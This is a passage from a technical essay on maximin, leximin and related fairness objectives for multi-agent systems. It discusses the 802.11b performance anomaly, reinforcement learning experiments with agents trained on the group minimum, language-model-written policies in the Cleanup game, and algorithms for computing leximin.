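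The assumption of equal maximums matters far more, and it fails in the example with the faulty agent, which can reach only 1.1 while the others can reach 10. Moving from A to B cuts the sum from 91 to 19.1, a loss of 79%, which is well above the limit of 66.9%. With unequal maximums the loss can be almost total. If the faulty agent can go from 0 to 0.01 only when nine others drop from 10 to 0.01, that change ranks higher under maximin even though the sum falls from 90 to 0.1. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) derives a separate max-min limit for agents with unequal maximums.

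A designer could restore the assumption by dividing each agent's return by that agent's own maximum. In A, the capable agents then score 1 and the faulty one scores 0.91. In B, the capable agents score 0.2 and the faulty one scores 1. Maximin now selects A, because the faulty agent already gets most of what it could get. This seems sensible for machines but can be harsh for people, because it treats someone with little to gain as having little cause for complaint. A patient who lives for three months, the most they could, would score 1, the same as a patient who lives for forty years when that is their maximum.

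### A slow laptop on a Wi-Fi network

Engineers built a similar problem into an early version of Wi-Fi, apparently by accident. Heusse, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Performance anomaly of 802.11b*, noticed that one device with a poor connection slowed down every other device on its network. The 802.11b standard runs at up to 11 megabits per second, but a device switches to 5.5, 2 or 1 when its transmissions keep failing, usually because it is far from the base station.

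Devices on the network share one radio channel, and in the long run each has an equal chance to send the next packet. A device running at 1 megabit per second takes about eleven times as long to send the same data as one running at 11, so it occupies the channel most of the time. The faster devices wait for it between packets, and every device ends up with the same throughput (data sent per second).

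Heusse and colleagues tested this by placing laptops near the base station and forcing one, Bali, to use slower rates. The table gives their measurements for Bali and a second laptop, Marie, which stayed at 11 Mbit/s throughout. Both sent data without waiting for acknowledgements. The totals were calculated for this report.

| Bali's bit rate (Mb/s) | Bali's throughput | Marie's throughput | Total |
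|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.09 | 3.36 | 6.45 |
| 5.5 | 2.38 | 2.42 | 4.80 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.26 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.52 |

Marie lost 77% of its throughput although nothing was wrong with it. With four laptops, the throughput of the three fast ones fell from 1.41–1.8 to 0.47–0.63.

Nobody had set the network to maximize the lowest throughput, but equal turns have that effect when every device always has data to send. Maximin would select equal throughput in that case, since any device that was ahead could give some of its time to the one with the lowest throughput.

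In another test, Bali moved around until its connection became so bad that it stopped sending, and Marie then got almost all the available throughput. So Bali reduced Marie's throughput most when it could still send a little, and had almost no effect once it could not send at all. A stuck agent also need not make the others worse off, provided something besides maximin gives them a reason to use what is available.

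A year later, Tan and Guttag (2004), in *Time-based Fairness Improves Performance in Multi-Rate WLANs*, proposed fixing this by giving devices equal time on the channel instead of equal numbers of packets. Their program runs on the base station and regulates the flow of packets to each device. It improved total performance in experiments where devices had different data rates.

A simplified calculation, which ignores the time devices spend on coordination, shows who gains and who loses when nine devices run at 11 megabits per second and one runs at 1 megabit per second.

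| Rule | Each fast device | Slow device | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal throughput (maximin) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Equal time | 1.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

With equal time, each fast device gets the throughput it would have had if the tenth device had been fast too, but the slow one loses more than four fifths of its throughput. Tan and Guttag still guarantee that no device gets worse access to the channel than it would if all the other devices ran at its rate. Ten slow devices would get 0.1 each, which is what the slow device gets here. The extra throughput it had before came from the fast devices' time.

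Equal time also maximizes the product of the throughputs, so in this setting it is the same as proportional fairness. Equalizing throughput can drastically reduce the total, so *Proportional Fairness in Multi-rate Wireless LANs* (2008) extends the approach to networks with several base stations.

In the Wi-Fi trade, the fast devices give up 11 units of throughput for each unit the slow one gains, which is much milder than the ratio of 720 to 1 in the move from A to B. It was still bad enough for some manufacturers to act. Tan and Guttag report that they were already giving newer, faster devices priority in ways that worked only with their own products. They also pointed out that people would have little reason to buy faster equipment if the network then slowed it down to match the old.

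### When everyone depends on the weakest

Maximin looks much better when the group makes something together and needs every member to do it. If the ten machines form a production line, and the numbers in A and B are how many items each can process per minute, the line moves at the speed of its slowest machine because every item has to pass through all ten. It produces 1 item per minute in A and 1.1 in B. B is the efficient choice because speeding up the slowest machine raises output by 10%, and slowing the other nine to 2 doesn't reduce output, since they are idle most of the time in A.

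However, the numbers in this example measure speed, and the designer wants output. If each machine's return is the output of the whole line, all ten machines have a return of 1 in A and 1.1 in B. The returns then add up to 10 in A and 11 in B, so the sum also favours B. The example gives a good reason to help the slowest machine, but no reason to prefer maximin to the sum once the returns measure output.

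Arrow made a similar point about Rawls's second answer to the case of the costly treatment, which was that such a case would not arise in practice. Rawls assumed that societies are "close-knit", so that when the better-off do better, the worst-off do too, for example because higher rewards pay for training and encourage better work. Arrow thought this was clearly false on the face of it, since a government can help the rich at the expense of the poor by cutting the top rate of income tax and welfare payments at the same time. He also argued that if everyone's fortunes did rise and fall together, maximin and the sum would recommend the same policies, and Rawls would have no disagreement left with utilitarians.

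Even Harsanyi found maximin useful as an approximation. He thought it gave much the same answers as utilitarianism in most situations while requiring less information, because it does not need detailed comparisons of how much different people gain. If a study based on maximin finds that the best top rate of income tax is 50%, he says, a utilitarian can infer that the right rate is no higher and probably not much lower. A designer could likewise treat a maximin result as an upper limit on how much the other agents should give up for the worst-off agent. For the ten agents, though, this limit is too loose to be useful, since it allows the nine capable agents to lose 80% of their returns.

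## What have agents trained on these objectives done?

A group trained on maximin can end up doing badly for two reasons. The objective may give its highest score to a bad outcome, as it does when it ranks B above A, or training may not reach the outcome with the highest score. Researchers can check for the second problem by scoring the result with the objective and looking for another policy in the same environment that scores higher. If there is one, training failed to maximize the objective, whether or not the objective ranks outcomes correctly.

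By this test, the worst results for maximin in the experiments below are failures of learning. The clearest example of trained agents leveling down comes instead from successful training on a reward for envy.

### Learning from one agent's returns

Many reinforcement learning algorithms follow a policy gradient. They run the current policy for a batch of episodes, then adjust its parameters so that the actions from high-return episodes become more likely. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version for maximin in which one controller chooses the actions for everybody. After each batch, the algorithm averages every agent's returns, finds the agent with the lowest average, and updates the policy using that agent's returns alone:

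$$g = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} R_{\hat{\imath}}(\tau) \sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the batch, $R_{\hat{\imath}}(\tau)$ is the worst-off agent's return in episode $\tau$, and the last term is the change in the parameters $\theta$ that would make the action at step $h$ more likely. The algorithm averages before it takes the minimum, so it maximizes the minimum of the averages rather than the average of the minimum.

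If the worst-off agent gets 0 in every episode of the batch, the whole expression is 0 and the policy doesn't change, however well or badly the other agents did. This can happen even when the worst-off agent could do well under a good policy. If it scores in only one episode out of 1,000 under the untrained policy, a batch of 20 episodes has a 98% chance of containing no success for that agent, which would leave the policy unchanged.

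If a stuck agent instead has a constant return of 1, the update reinforces every action in the batch equally. These effects cancel out on average because the action probabilities must sum to 1, but in a small batch they don't cancel exactly, and the policy drifts at random. If the drift lowers a capable agent's average return below 1, that agent becomes the worst-off and the algorithm starts learning from its returns.

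Ju and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't use this gradient. For an environment with few states, it calculates how often the controller should take each action in each state. Each agent's expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so finding the highest minimum is a convex optimization problem, which standard software can solve efficiently. When the environment is unknown, the algorithm gives rarely tried actions the highest value consistent with the data, so it tries them. With this method, an agent that scores only under an unusual policy is much less of an obstacle, even though the objective is the same.

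The tests of both methods used random environments with two states, two actions and two agents, in episodes of three steps. The convex method came very close to the best policy after about 550 episodes. The gradient method nearly reached it within 1,000 updates of 20 episodes each. But every reward in these simulations was between 0.1 and 1, so every agent scored above zero, and the gradient never vanished for the reason given above.

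### Four agents and one resource

*Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* compared its fair-efficient reward with maximin in three games. The 2019 experiments used small neural networks trained on desktop computers, so they are better evidence of how training on the minimum can go wrong than of how well it would work now.

In the first game, four agents move around a grid of 25 squares, one of which holds a resource. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends on that square, and two agents can't occupy the same square. Each agent sees only its immediate surroundings. If the agents took equal turns and lost no time changing places, each would average 0.25 per step. The table gives the average results of five training runs.

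| Training objective | Time the resource was in use | Worst-off agent's reward per step | Best-off agent's reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own reward | 96% | 0 | 0.88 |
| Average | 84% | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Minimum | 47% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Minimum plus 0.01 times the average | 63% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Fair-efficient reward (full method) | 90% | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Among self-interested agents, one held the resource for most of the episode. Training on the minimum reward raised the worst-off agent's reward from 0 to 0.07, but cut the best-off agent's from 0.88 to 0.16 and left the resource idle more than half the time. A reader who saw only those two rows could reasonably conclude that maximin gave up most of the group's reward for a small gain, as it does when it ranks B above A.

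The last row suggests otherwise, because the worst-off agent under the full method got 0.18, slightly more than the *best-off* agent got when the group trained on the minimum. The variation between runs is large enough for the two to overlap, but on average maximin training left every agent worse off than it could have been. Maximin itself ranks the full method's outcome higher, since the worst-off agent gets 0.18 instead of 0.07, but the agents trained on maximin failed to find that outcome.

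According to the paper, this happens because the group's minimum depends on what all the agents do, so it is hard for any one of them to improve it alone. If one of the four agents steps off the resource so that another can use it, the shared score goes up only if the agent with the lowest reward then finds the resource. The agent that stepped off may not be able to see the one with the lowest reward.

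One possible solution is a central policy that sees everything and chooses all four agents' moves, but this did even worse. When trained on the minimum, it used the resource only 12% of the time and the worst-off agent got 0. Each agent had five possible moves, so the policy had 625 combinations to choose from at every step. It also did worse than separate agents when trained on the average (61% instead of 84%), so the difficulty isn't specific to maximin.

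The full method uses a hierarchy to avoid part of the problem. Each agent has a controller that picks one of four sub-policies every 25 steps. One sub-policy learns to collect the agent's own reward, and the other three learn to behave in ways that are easy to tell apart. Only the controller learns from the fair-efficient reward. After training, the controller tended to pick the self-interested sub-policy when its agent was below the group's average and one of the other three when its agent was above average.

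Without the hierarchy, the fair-efficient reward did only a little better than the minimum, with 57% use and a reward of 0.10 for the worst-off agent. Adding the hierarchy to agents trained on the minimum raised use from 47% to 62% and the worst-off agent's reward from 0.07 to 0.09. The hierarchy also brings in each agent's own reward, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method. Still, it fits the view that agents trained on the minimum alone had trouble learning to use the resource.

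### When the minimum stays near zero

The second game is about the Matthew effect, the tendency of the rich to get richer. Ten agents modelled on Pac-Man start with different sizes and speeds and hunt for ghosts that don't move. When an agent eats a ghost, a new one appears somewhere else. The agent gets a reward of 1 and becomes bigger and faster, up to a limit, so an early lead tends to grow.

| Training objective | Ghosts eaten by the group | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent |
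|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 84 | 1 | 22 |
| Each agent's own reward | 791 | 1 | 202 |
| Average | 527 | 2 | 126 |
| Minimum | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| Minimum plus 0.01 times the average | 441 | 1 | 103 |
| Fair-efficient reward without the hierarchy | 251 | 23 | 26 |
| Fair-efficient reward (full method) | 830 | 79 | 94 |

Agents trained to maximize the minimum ate fewer ghosts than agents that moved at random. According to the paper, the trained agents couldn't learn a reasonable policy because the minimum was always close to 0. If one agent out of ten eats no ghosts, the other nine get the same score whether they eat a hundred ghosts or none.

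That explains why they learned nothing useful, but not why they did worse than agents moving at random. Updates based on noise may have pushed the ten agents' shared policy towards repeating a few moves, so that they covered less ground. Maximin ranks random movement above what these agents did, because the worst-off random agent ate one ghost.

Adding 0.01 times the average to the minimum raised the total from 18 to 441. But the worst-off agent still ate only one ghost, so almost all of the improvement must have come from the average.

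The result of using the fair-efficient reward without the hierarchy looks more like leveling down. The differences between agents, relative to their average, were about as small as with the full method, but each agent ate 23 to 26 ghosts instead of 79 to 94. Once again, the better outcome scores higher on the objective, because the fair-efficient reward rises with the average when the relative differences stay the same. The version without the hierarchy also took about 6,000 episodes to settle, compared with 300 for the full method.

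The group that shared most evenly also ate the most, slightly more than the self-interested agents. Ten agents of similar size covered the area better than a few very large ones. The same outcome is therefore best by both maximin and the sum, and the agents trained on the minimum ended up furthest from it.

In the third game, the designer does want the highest minimum. Five agents collect gems of three types, and each needs its own combination to make its part of a product. A finished product needs one part from every agent, so the number of products equals the lowest number of parts any agent makes. A full set of parts takes 12 gems, and a game contains 700, enough for at most 58 products.

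Training on the average produced only 9 products. The most productive agent made 71 parts, but most of them were useless without the other parts. Training on the minimum produced 20 products and self-interested agents made 19, a difference well within the variation between runs. The full fair-efficient method produced 48. The minimum was therefore a poor training signal, even though it was exactly the right thing to measure here. The agents also received small rewards for picking up any gem, and an agent could not tell from the group's minimum which gem the slowest member needed.

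### Ten programs and a polluted river

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, had language models write the agents' policies as Python programs instead of training neural networks. The model writes a program, receives a report on how the agents did, and revises the program. Every agent runs the same program, but the program uses the agent's number, so agent 3 can behave differently from agent 7.

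The main test was Cleanup, a game in which ten agents live beside an orchard and a river. Each apple is worth a reward of 1. Waste builds up in the river, and apples stop growing when there is too much of it. An agent loses 1 each time it removes waste, while everyone benefits from the extra apples. Agents can also hit one another with a beam, and the target loses 50. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and efficiency is the group's total return divided by 1,000.

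Gallego first tried an existing tool that improves only the instructions given to the language model. With maximin as the target and Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the programs, one run collapsed, with every agent cleaning and none eating. Efficiency was −2.87, and the equality score was 1.00, the value for perfectly equal returns. At first sight, this is what Parfit's objection would lead one to expect, because a fairness objective made every agent equally badly off.

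But the collapse scores badly on maximin. An efficiency of −2.87 means an average return of −287 per agent, and the worst-off agent can't have done better than the average. Programs that Sonnet wrote from the original instructions had an average minimum of −151. If all ten agents had stood still for the whole episode, each would have got 0. Maximin ranks both outcomes above the collapse, so the search failed by the standard it was supposed to meet.

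The same kind of collapse can happen without any fairness objective, when a model can't write a program that performs the task. Gemma 4 26B is a smaller, weaker language model with freely available weights. Its initial instructions were to maximize reward per agent, with no mention of fairness. Its agents cleaned constantly, collected no apples, and got −1,000 each.

Gallego then let a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, act as a researcher and rewrite the instructions, the feedback and the library of helper functions. The model kept a change only if the resulting program scored higher in separate test episodes. The test averaged each agent's returns before taking the lowest. The table compares searches for the highest sum with searches for the highest minimum. Gemini and Sonnet had two runs for each objective, and Gemma had one.

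| Model writing the programs | Objective | Efficiency | Equality | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sum | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Minimum | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sum | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimum | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Sum | 0.87 | −1.11 | −371 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Minimum | 1.71 | 0.94 | 137 |

With Gemini, switching from the sum to the minimum lowered the group's total by 40, or about 1%, and raised the lowest return by 501. This is close to the game of film and ballet, where taking turns helps the worse-off player for free. The searches for the highest sum gave some agents the permanent job of cleaning, and those agents lost more from cleaning than they gained from apples. Three of the four searches by Gemini and Sonnet for the highest minimum found a rota instead. In a typical version, agent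 $i$ cleans at step $t$ if

$$\left(i + \left\lfloor t/50 \right\rfloor\right) \bmod 10 < 2$$

Two agents clean at any moment, and each cleans for 100 steps out of every 500. In the fourth search, all the agents switched together between cleaning and collecting, depending on how much waste there was. None of the four searches for the highest sum produced an explicit fairness mechanism, although the researcher model started in every case with the same general advice, which did not mention rotas.

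Sonnet's results look more like a real trade-off, since the total fell by 550 while the lowest return rose by 375. However, Gemini achieved a lowest return of 290 with hardly any loss of efficiency, and its program would work just as well in the same game if Sonnet had written it. Sonnet's lowest return of 179 therefore falls well short of the outcome maximin ranks highest. Gallego attributes the gap to Sonnet having difficulty writing complicated coordination rules from general hints.

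Gemma's group had a higher total when the search aimed for the highest minimum than when it aimed for the highest total. Gallego suggests that maximin led the researcher to rotas and other coordination rules that raised total output too, while the search for the highest total got stuck on a worse solution. The difference could also be luck, since each objective had only one run.

Gallego didn't run maximin searches in a second game, Gathering, where four agents share apples that grow back on a timer and nobody has to clean. Maximizing the sum there already gave the worst-off agent about 580, compared with an average of a little over 620, so maximin had little room to improve that agent's result.

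These results are encouraging for maximin, but the conditions suited it. One program controlled every agent and had access to the whole map, so the agents had no separate interests and none lacked information about the map. They were also equally able. A rota works because any of them can clean and any can eat the apples that result.

### Keeping the minimum out of the agents' rewards

If the minimum is a poor signal for individual agents, a designer can use it elsewhere in the system. In *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, several agents must each reach a different goal without colliding. At every step of training, a separate algorithm assigns the goals to minimize the longest distance any agent still has to travel. Each agent's reward depends on its distance from its assigned goal, so the agent gets useful feedback at every step, even if another agent is lost.

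This method applies maximin to distances. During training, an optimization algorithm handles the hard part, assigning goals to agents, instead of leaving it to trial and error. After training, the agents receive no assignments and have to choose goals based on what they can observe nearby.

The paper illustrates the effect with one episode involving three agents. Agents trained to minimize total distance covered 9.36 units between them. Agents trained on the fair assignments, with an extra reward for travelling similar distances, covered 9.82, about 5% more. But the last of them arrived after 62% of the available time instead of 68%, so the fair version was quicker if the group's job is finished only when every agent is in place.

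In the same episode, the agents trained with random assignments had the most even distances, but one of the three never reached a goal. This group would still have ranked first on the fairness score alone. In larger tests, agents trained with random assignments also covered fewer goals than the others.

In Dodwadmath and Maghsudi's method, agents keep their selfish rewards, and a mediator decides which agent leads by choosing first at each stage. The mediator estimates every agent's future return and uses the lowest estimate only to compare possible leaders. It can therefore keep learning about the agents that are ahead, whereas the gradient that Ju and colleagues derived leaves them out.

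The mediator also keeps a record of past rewards, so an agent that acted fairly as leader can get the role again. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi report that this made selfish agents act more fairly and that the returns were fairer than under the alternatives they tested. The method requires agents to accept the mediator's choice of leader.

### Envious agents that level down

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on the envy and guilt rewards. In one of their games, Harvest, agents collect apples, which grow back faster when there are other apples nearby. If the agents strip an area, nothing grows there again. Selfish agents take too many apples too soon.

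Envious agents learned to fine those that took too much, and the group then harvested more sustainably, even when only one of its five agents was envious. But each fine takes 1 reward from the agent that imposes it and 50 from the target, so a single fine destroys as much reward as 51 apples provide. Hughes and colleagues describe the resulting cooperation as grossly inefficient because the group lost so much reward to fines.

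Envy didn't help in their version of Cleanup, because fining a free-rider makes it worse off without making cleaning more attractive. Guilt worked better, because an agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, which lets the others catch up. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned and the group did well without heavy fines. But most of the group had to feel guilty, since selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.

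The fines in Harvest eventually left the group with more, so none of this is strictly leveling down. A smaller experiment is much closer to Parfit's examples. Two agents collect apples in separate rooms, and one room has twice as many apples as the other. The agent in the poorer room can press a button that removes every apple the other agent hasn't yet collected, but it gets nothing for doing so. Selfish agents didn't press the button, but envious ones did.

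The arithmetic shows why. Suppose the rooms contain 10 and 20 apples and the weight on envy is 5. If the poorer agent leaves the button alone, its adjusted score is $10 - 5 \times 10 = -40$. If it presses the button when the other agent has collected 10, both finish with 10 and its adjusted score is 10. One agent has lost 10 apples, neither has gained any, and the objective counts this as an improvement of 50. (With running totals of recent rewards, as in the experiment, the exact scores would differ.)

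More training wouldn't fix this, because the agent has already learned to do what its reward favours. Maximin, by contrast, would give the agents no reason to press the button, since leveling down never raises the minimum.

Two related games show that guilt can also lead agents to level up. In one, the richer agent can press a button that gives the poorer one extra apples from an outside supply. In the other, the button gives an agent's own uneaten apples to one that has none. In both games, guilty agents pressed the button significantly more often than selfish ones, even when pressing it could only lower their own return.

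### What a disabled agent would change

The tests of maximin and its relatives described here provide little evidence about the example with the faulty machine, because in each test there was some way to help whichever agent was behind. The smallest Pac-Man could still eat and grow, all ten agents in Cleanup ran the same program, and any agent in the navigation task could head for any goal.

The ghost game gives the best indication of what would happen if one agent could never score. A learning algorithm gets the same zeros from such an agent as from one that hasn't learned to score yet. If one of the four agents in the job-scheduling game can't move and starts away from the resource, all policies tie, as they do with any agent stuck at 0, and the other three have no reason to go near the resource.

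The outcome might look like the failure in the ghost game, but the cause would be different. In the ghost game, much better policies existed and maximin ranked them higher, so better training could in principle have found them. With the disabled agent, a perfect learner would be no more likely to use the resource than a bad one. The hierarchy might still get the other three agents working, but only because one of its sub-policies learns from each agent's own reward.

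An agent that can improve only slightly creates the opposite danger. In the move from A to B, the faulty agent gains only 0.1. If its returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 1, a designer would need about 800 episodes of each policy before that gain was twice its standard error, while the capable agents' losses would be obvious after a few episodes.

Poor learning can therefore hide a bad ranking. Suppose a designer trains the ten agents on the sum, which leads them to A, and then briefly on maximin. The signal favouring B may be too weak to have much effect, and the capable agents may keep most of their returns. The designer could easily conclude that maximin is harmless in this group, even though the same objective would lead to B with more episodes or a better algorithm.

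## What does leximin repair, and what does it leave?

Leximin repairs maximin's indifference to waste. If nothing can help the faulty agent, leximin still ranks outcomes by how well the other nine do. But it still sacrifices those nine for a small gain to the worst-off agent. Like maximin, it ranks B above A because the worst-off agent gets 1.1 in B and 1 in A.

### Why leximin never levels down

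The proof that leximin satisfies strong Pareto compares sorted lists. Suppose that no agent has a lower return in $R$ than in $R'$, and at least one has a higher return. Raising some of the numbers in a list cannot lower its $k$-th lowest value, so

$$R_{(k)} \ge R'_{(k)} \quad \text{for every } k$$

The returns in $R$ also have a higher sum, so the two sorted lists differ somewhere. At the first position where they differ, $R$ has the higher value, so leximin ranks $R$ above $R'$. Leximin therefore always ranks the leveled-down outcome lower.

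A and C both have a lowest return of 1, but the second-lowest is 10 in A and 2 in C, so leximin ranks A higher. In Frankfurt's example, forty units of a resource can keep eight of ten people alive. If the returns measure survival, leximin ranks saving eight above saving nobody, because the two lowest returns are 0 either way but the third-lowest is 1 when eight are saved and 0 when nobody is.

However, when the worst-off agent is stuck, leximin gives the same absolute priority to the next-worst-off agent. Suppose the faulty agent is stuck at a return of 1, and a second agent, with a worn battery, can rise from 2 to 2.1 only if the other eight each drop from 10 to 3. Leximin requires this change, while maximin merely permits it because the lowest return is 1 either way.

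### The sacrifice that remains

*On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, by Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, describes leximin as favouring even a very small benefit to a worse-off person over very large benefits to others. The move from A to B is such a trade. Because the lowest returns in A and B differ, leximin ranks the two by those returns alone, and the nine losses of 8 don't affect the ranking.

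Leximin does not measure the size of a loss because it uses only the order of the returns. If a designer replaced every return with its logarithm, the differences between returns would change, but leximin would rank the outcomes as before.

Leximin's result can also depend on whether the faulty agent gains a tiny amount or nothing. In the earlier calculation, where the faulty agent gained $kx$ when each of the others gave up $x$, leximin selects the same equal returns as maximin for any $k$ above zero. When $k$ is exactly zero, leximin lets the capable agents keep everything, so the group's total is 91, compared with about 10 when $k$ is very small.

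### Why some egalitarians end up with leximin

An argument for leximin starts from Hammond's equity condition, which the economist Peter Hammond proposed in the 1970s. Suppose two outcomes differ for only two agents, and one agent is worse off than the other in both. In the second outcome, the gap is smaller because the worse-off agent has gained and the better-off one has lost. Under this condition, the second outcome is at least as good as the first.

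This sounds modest, since it concerns only two agents and never reverses their order. But it sets no limit on how much one agent may lose for the other's gain. Together with Pareto, it leads from A to B in ten steps:

1. Raise the faulty agent from 1 to 1.01 and lower one capable agent from 10 to 1.9. Hammond's condition says that this is no worse.
2. Do the same with each of the other eight capable agents, raising the faulty agent by 0.01 each time. The faulty agent is now at 1.09 and the others are at 1.9.
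3. Move to B, where the faulty agent has 1.1 and the others have 2. Every agent gains, so weak Pareto says that this is better.

If each step is at least as good as the one before and the last is better, B is better than A. The same construction works for any two outcomes that leximin ranks differently, provided that it doesn't matter which agent has which return (anonymity). Leximin is therefore the only complete and consistent ranking that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond's condition.

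Someone who thinks B is worse than A would most naturally reject Hammond's condition, since its first use here takes 8.1 from one agent to give another 0.01. Sakamoto's non-aggregation principle protects a badly-off person's great gain against tiny losses to others, so it does not support a trade like this one.

In *On the possibility of Paretian egalitarianism* (2004), the economist Bertil Tungodden and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne examine the view that equality should be promoted only when this does not conflict with the Pareto principle. This view never favours leveling down. But they prove that, given some widely accepted assumptions, certain versions of it are incoherent and the rest share leximin's "monomaniacal focus" on the worst-off, which the view seemed to offer a way to avoid.

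With two agents, leximin and Paretian egalitarianism coincide. Pareto does not rank returns of 4 and 6 against returns of 3 and 20, even if we sort the returns first, because the first outcome has the higher minimum and the second has the higher maximum. The outcome with the higher minimum and lower maximum must be more equal, so the Paretian egalitarian chooses 4 and 6, as leximin does. Whenever Pareto does rank two outcomes, leximin agrees with it.

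With three agents, a more equal outcome can have a lower minimum, and the view can contradict itself. The following example (which is not from their paper) measures inequality by the gap between the highest and lowest returns:

| Comparison of returns | Higher-ranked outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10 and 2, 5, 5 | 2, 5, 10 | Pareto |
| 2, 5, 5 and 1, 6, 7 | 2, 5, 5 | Pareto is silent, and the gap is 3 instead of 6 |
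| 1, 6, 7 and 2, 5, 10 | 1, 6, 7 | Pareto is silent, and the gap is 6 instead of 8 |

Each outcome ranks below one of the others, so none of them is best. Variance gives the same circle.

Tungodden and Vallentyne end by questioning one of their assumptions, contraction consistency, which requires that the best option in a set remain the best after we remove some of the others. Without this assumption, a designer could first discard every option that is worse for someone and better for nobody than another available option, then choose the most equal of the rest. From the three outcomes in the table, the designer would discard 2, 5, 5 and choose 1, 6, 7. If 2, 5, 10 were unavailable, the designer would choose 2, 5, 5 instead.

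*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* has this structure, since it minimizes unfairness among Pareto-efficient models. This does not always help the worst-off. In the example, it chooses 1, 6, 7 over 2, 5, 10, which lowers the minimum from 2 to 1 and the total from 17 to 14.

A separate dispute is whether leximin is egalitarian at all. In *The value of equality*, Tungodden (2003) reviewed several claims by egalitarian philosophers from an economist's standpoint, including that egalitarians should reject Pareto and that leximin is not egalitarian. In *Equality, priority or what?*, Temkin (2003) responded to him on Pareto, leximin, Hammond's condition and other points, and argued that priority for the worse-off is no substitute for equality.

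In Parfit's example, leximin ranks the outcome (5, 9) above (5, 5) and includes no penalty for its inequality, whereas Temkin would still count that inequality as a flaw. Leximin therefore cannot capture everything that a telic egalitarian values, but this doesn't matter to a designer who only wants to help the worse-off agents.

### How to compute it

No single formula can give outcomes scores that match leximin's ranking, but an algorithm can find the best outcome in rounds. Suppose three agents share twelve hours of processor time and each earns 1 per hour. The first agent can use at most 2 hours and the second at most 4.

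The algorithm first maximizes the minimum return, which gives 2. It then checks which agents could rise above 2 without pushing another below it. The first agent can't, so the algorithm fixes its return at 2. Next it maximizes the minimum for the remaining two agents, which gives 4, and fixes the second agent's return there. The third agent gets the remaining 6 hours. Maximin alone would also have allowed 2 for each agent, with half the processor time unused.

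This procedure works when the group can mix outcomes, for example by choosing between them at random and counting expected returns. If each remaining agent could rise above the minimum separately, a mixture would raise all of them at once, so the minimum would not have been as high as possible. At least one agent must therefore be stuck in each round. Without mixing, the procedure can fail. If the only options give two agents returns of 3 and 1 or 1 and 3, the highest minimum is 1, but each agent can rise above it, so there is no agent to fix at 1.

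An alternative avoids the search for stuck agents by maximizing the lowest return, then the sum of the lowest two, then the sum of the lowest three, and so on, without lowering any sum it has already reached. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to show how to find a leximin outcome with any solver that takes a non-negative weight for each agent and finds the outcome with the highest weighted sum of returns.

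In each round, a binary search tests possible values for the next sum. To test a value, the method tries weights for the agents and calls the solver to check whether they break a constraint. After a manageable number of calls, the method can either build a lottery over outcomes that reaches the value or establish that the value is too high. The final lottery uses relatively few outcomes, even if there are exponentially many to choose from.

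When agents' values for separate items add up, dividing the items to maximize the minimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Maximizing a weighted sum is easy, because each item goes to the agent with the highest weighted value for it. With the reduction, Hartman and colleagues can therefore find an exact leximin lottery in polynomial time. The lottery is leximin in expected returns, so it first maximizes the lowest average return of any agent, not the average of the lowest return, and would accept a coin toss for an indivisible prize.

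If the solver is only approximate, and always reaches at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best weighted sum, the lottery keeps the same factor. Hartman and colleagues prove that leximin ranks its expected returns at least as high as those of any other lottery after multiplying the latter by $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \succeq_{\text{leximin}} \alpha\, \mathbb{E}[R'] \quad \text{for every lottery } R'$$

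This guarantee permits leveling down that exact leximin rules out. Suppose the faulty agent is stuck at 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.9. An outcome that gives every agent 0.91 passes the test, because 0.91 is more than 0.9 times 1 and the comparison ends there, even though every agent does better in A. The algorithm may do better than this guarantee requires.

In reinforcement learning, each call to the solver could be an ordinary training run on a weighted sum of the agents' rewards. Designers rarely know $\alpha$ for such a run. The method also requires non-negative returns, which excludes games like Cleanup unless the designer adds a constant to every return. Adding a constant does not change how exact leximin ranks outcomes, but $\alpha$ then applies to the increased returns. If the constant is 1,000, an $\alpha$ of 0.9 allows an error of about 100 in the lowest return.

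### When returns are noisy

Leximin compares the second-lowest returns only if the lowest are exactly equal. Returns estimated from a finite number of episodes almost never are, so in practice leximin usually gives the same ranking as maximin. A measurement error, however small, can make either objective rank C above A.

More data does not solve this problem. Suppose the faulty agent's returns vary between episodes but have the same distribution under A and C. Its measured average will be higher in C about half the time, whether the designer runs ten episodes or ten million. The estimates get closer together with more episodes, but leximin depends only on which one is higher.

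Sometimes a designer can restore the tie by testing both policies with the same random events. If the faulty agent's return doesn't depend on what the others do, it will be identical in both tests. Repeating the random events is easy in a simulation with separate random numbers for each agent and much harder with real robots.

### Adding a little of the average

Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, proposed a score that breaks ties without sorting, which they call regularized maximin fairness:

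$$W_{\text{reg}} = \min_i R_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i$$

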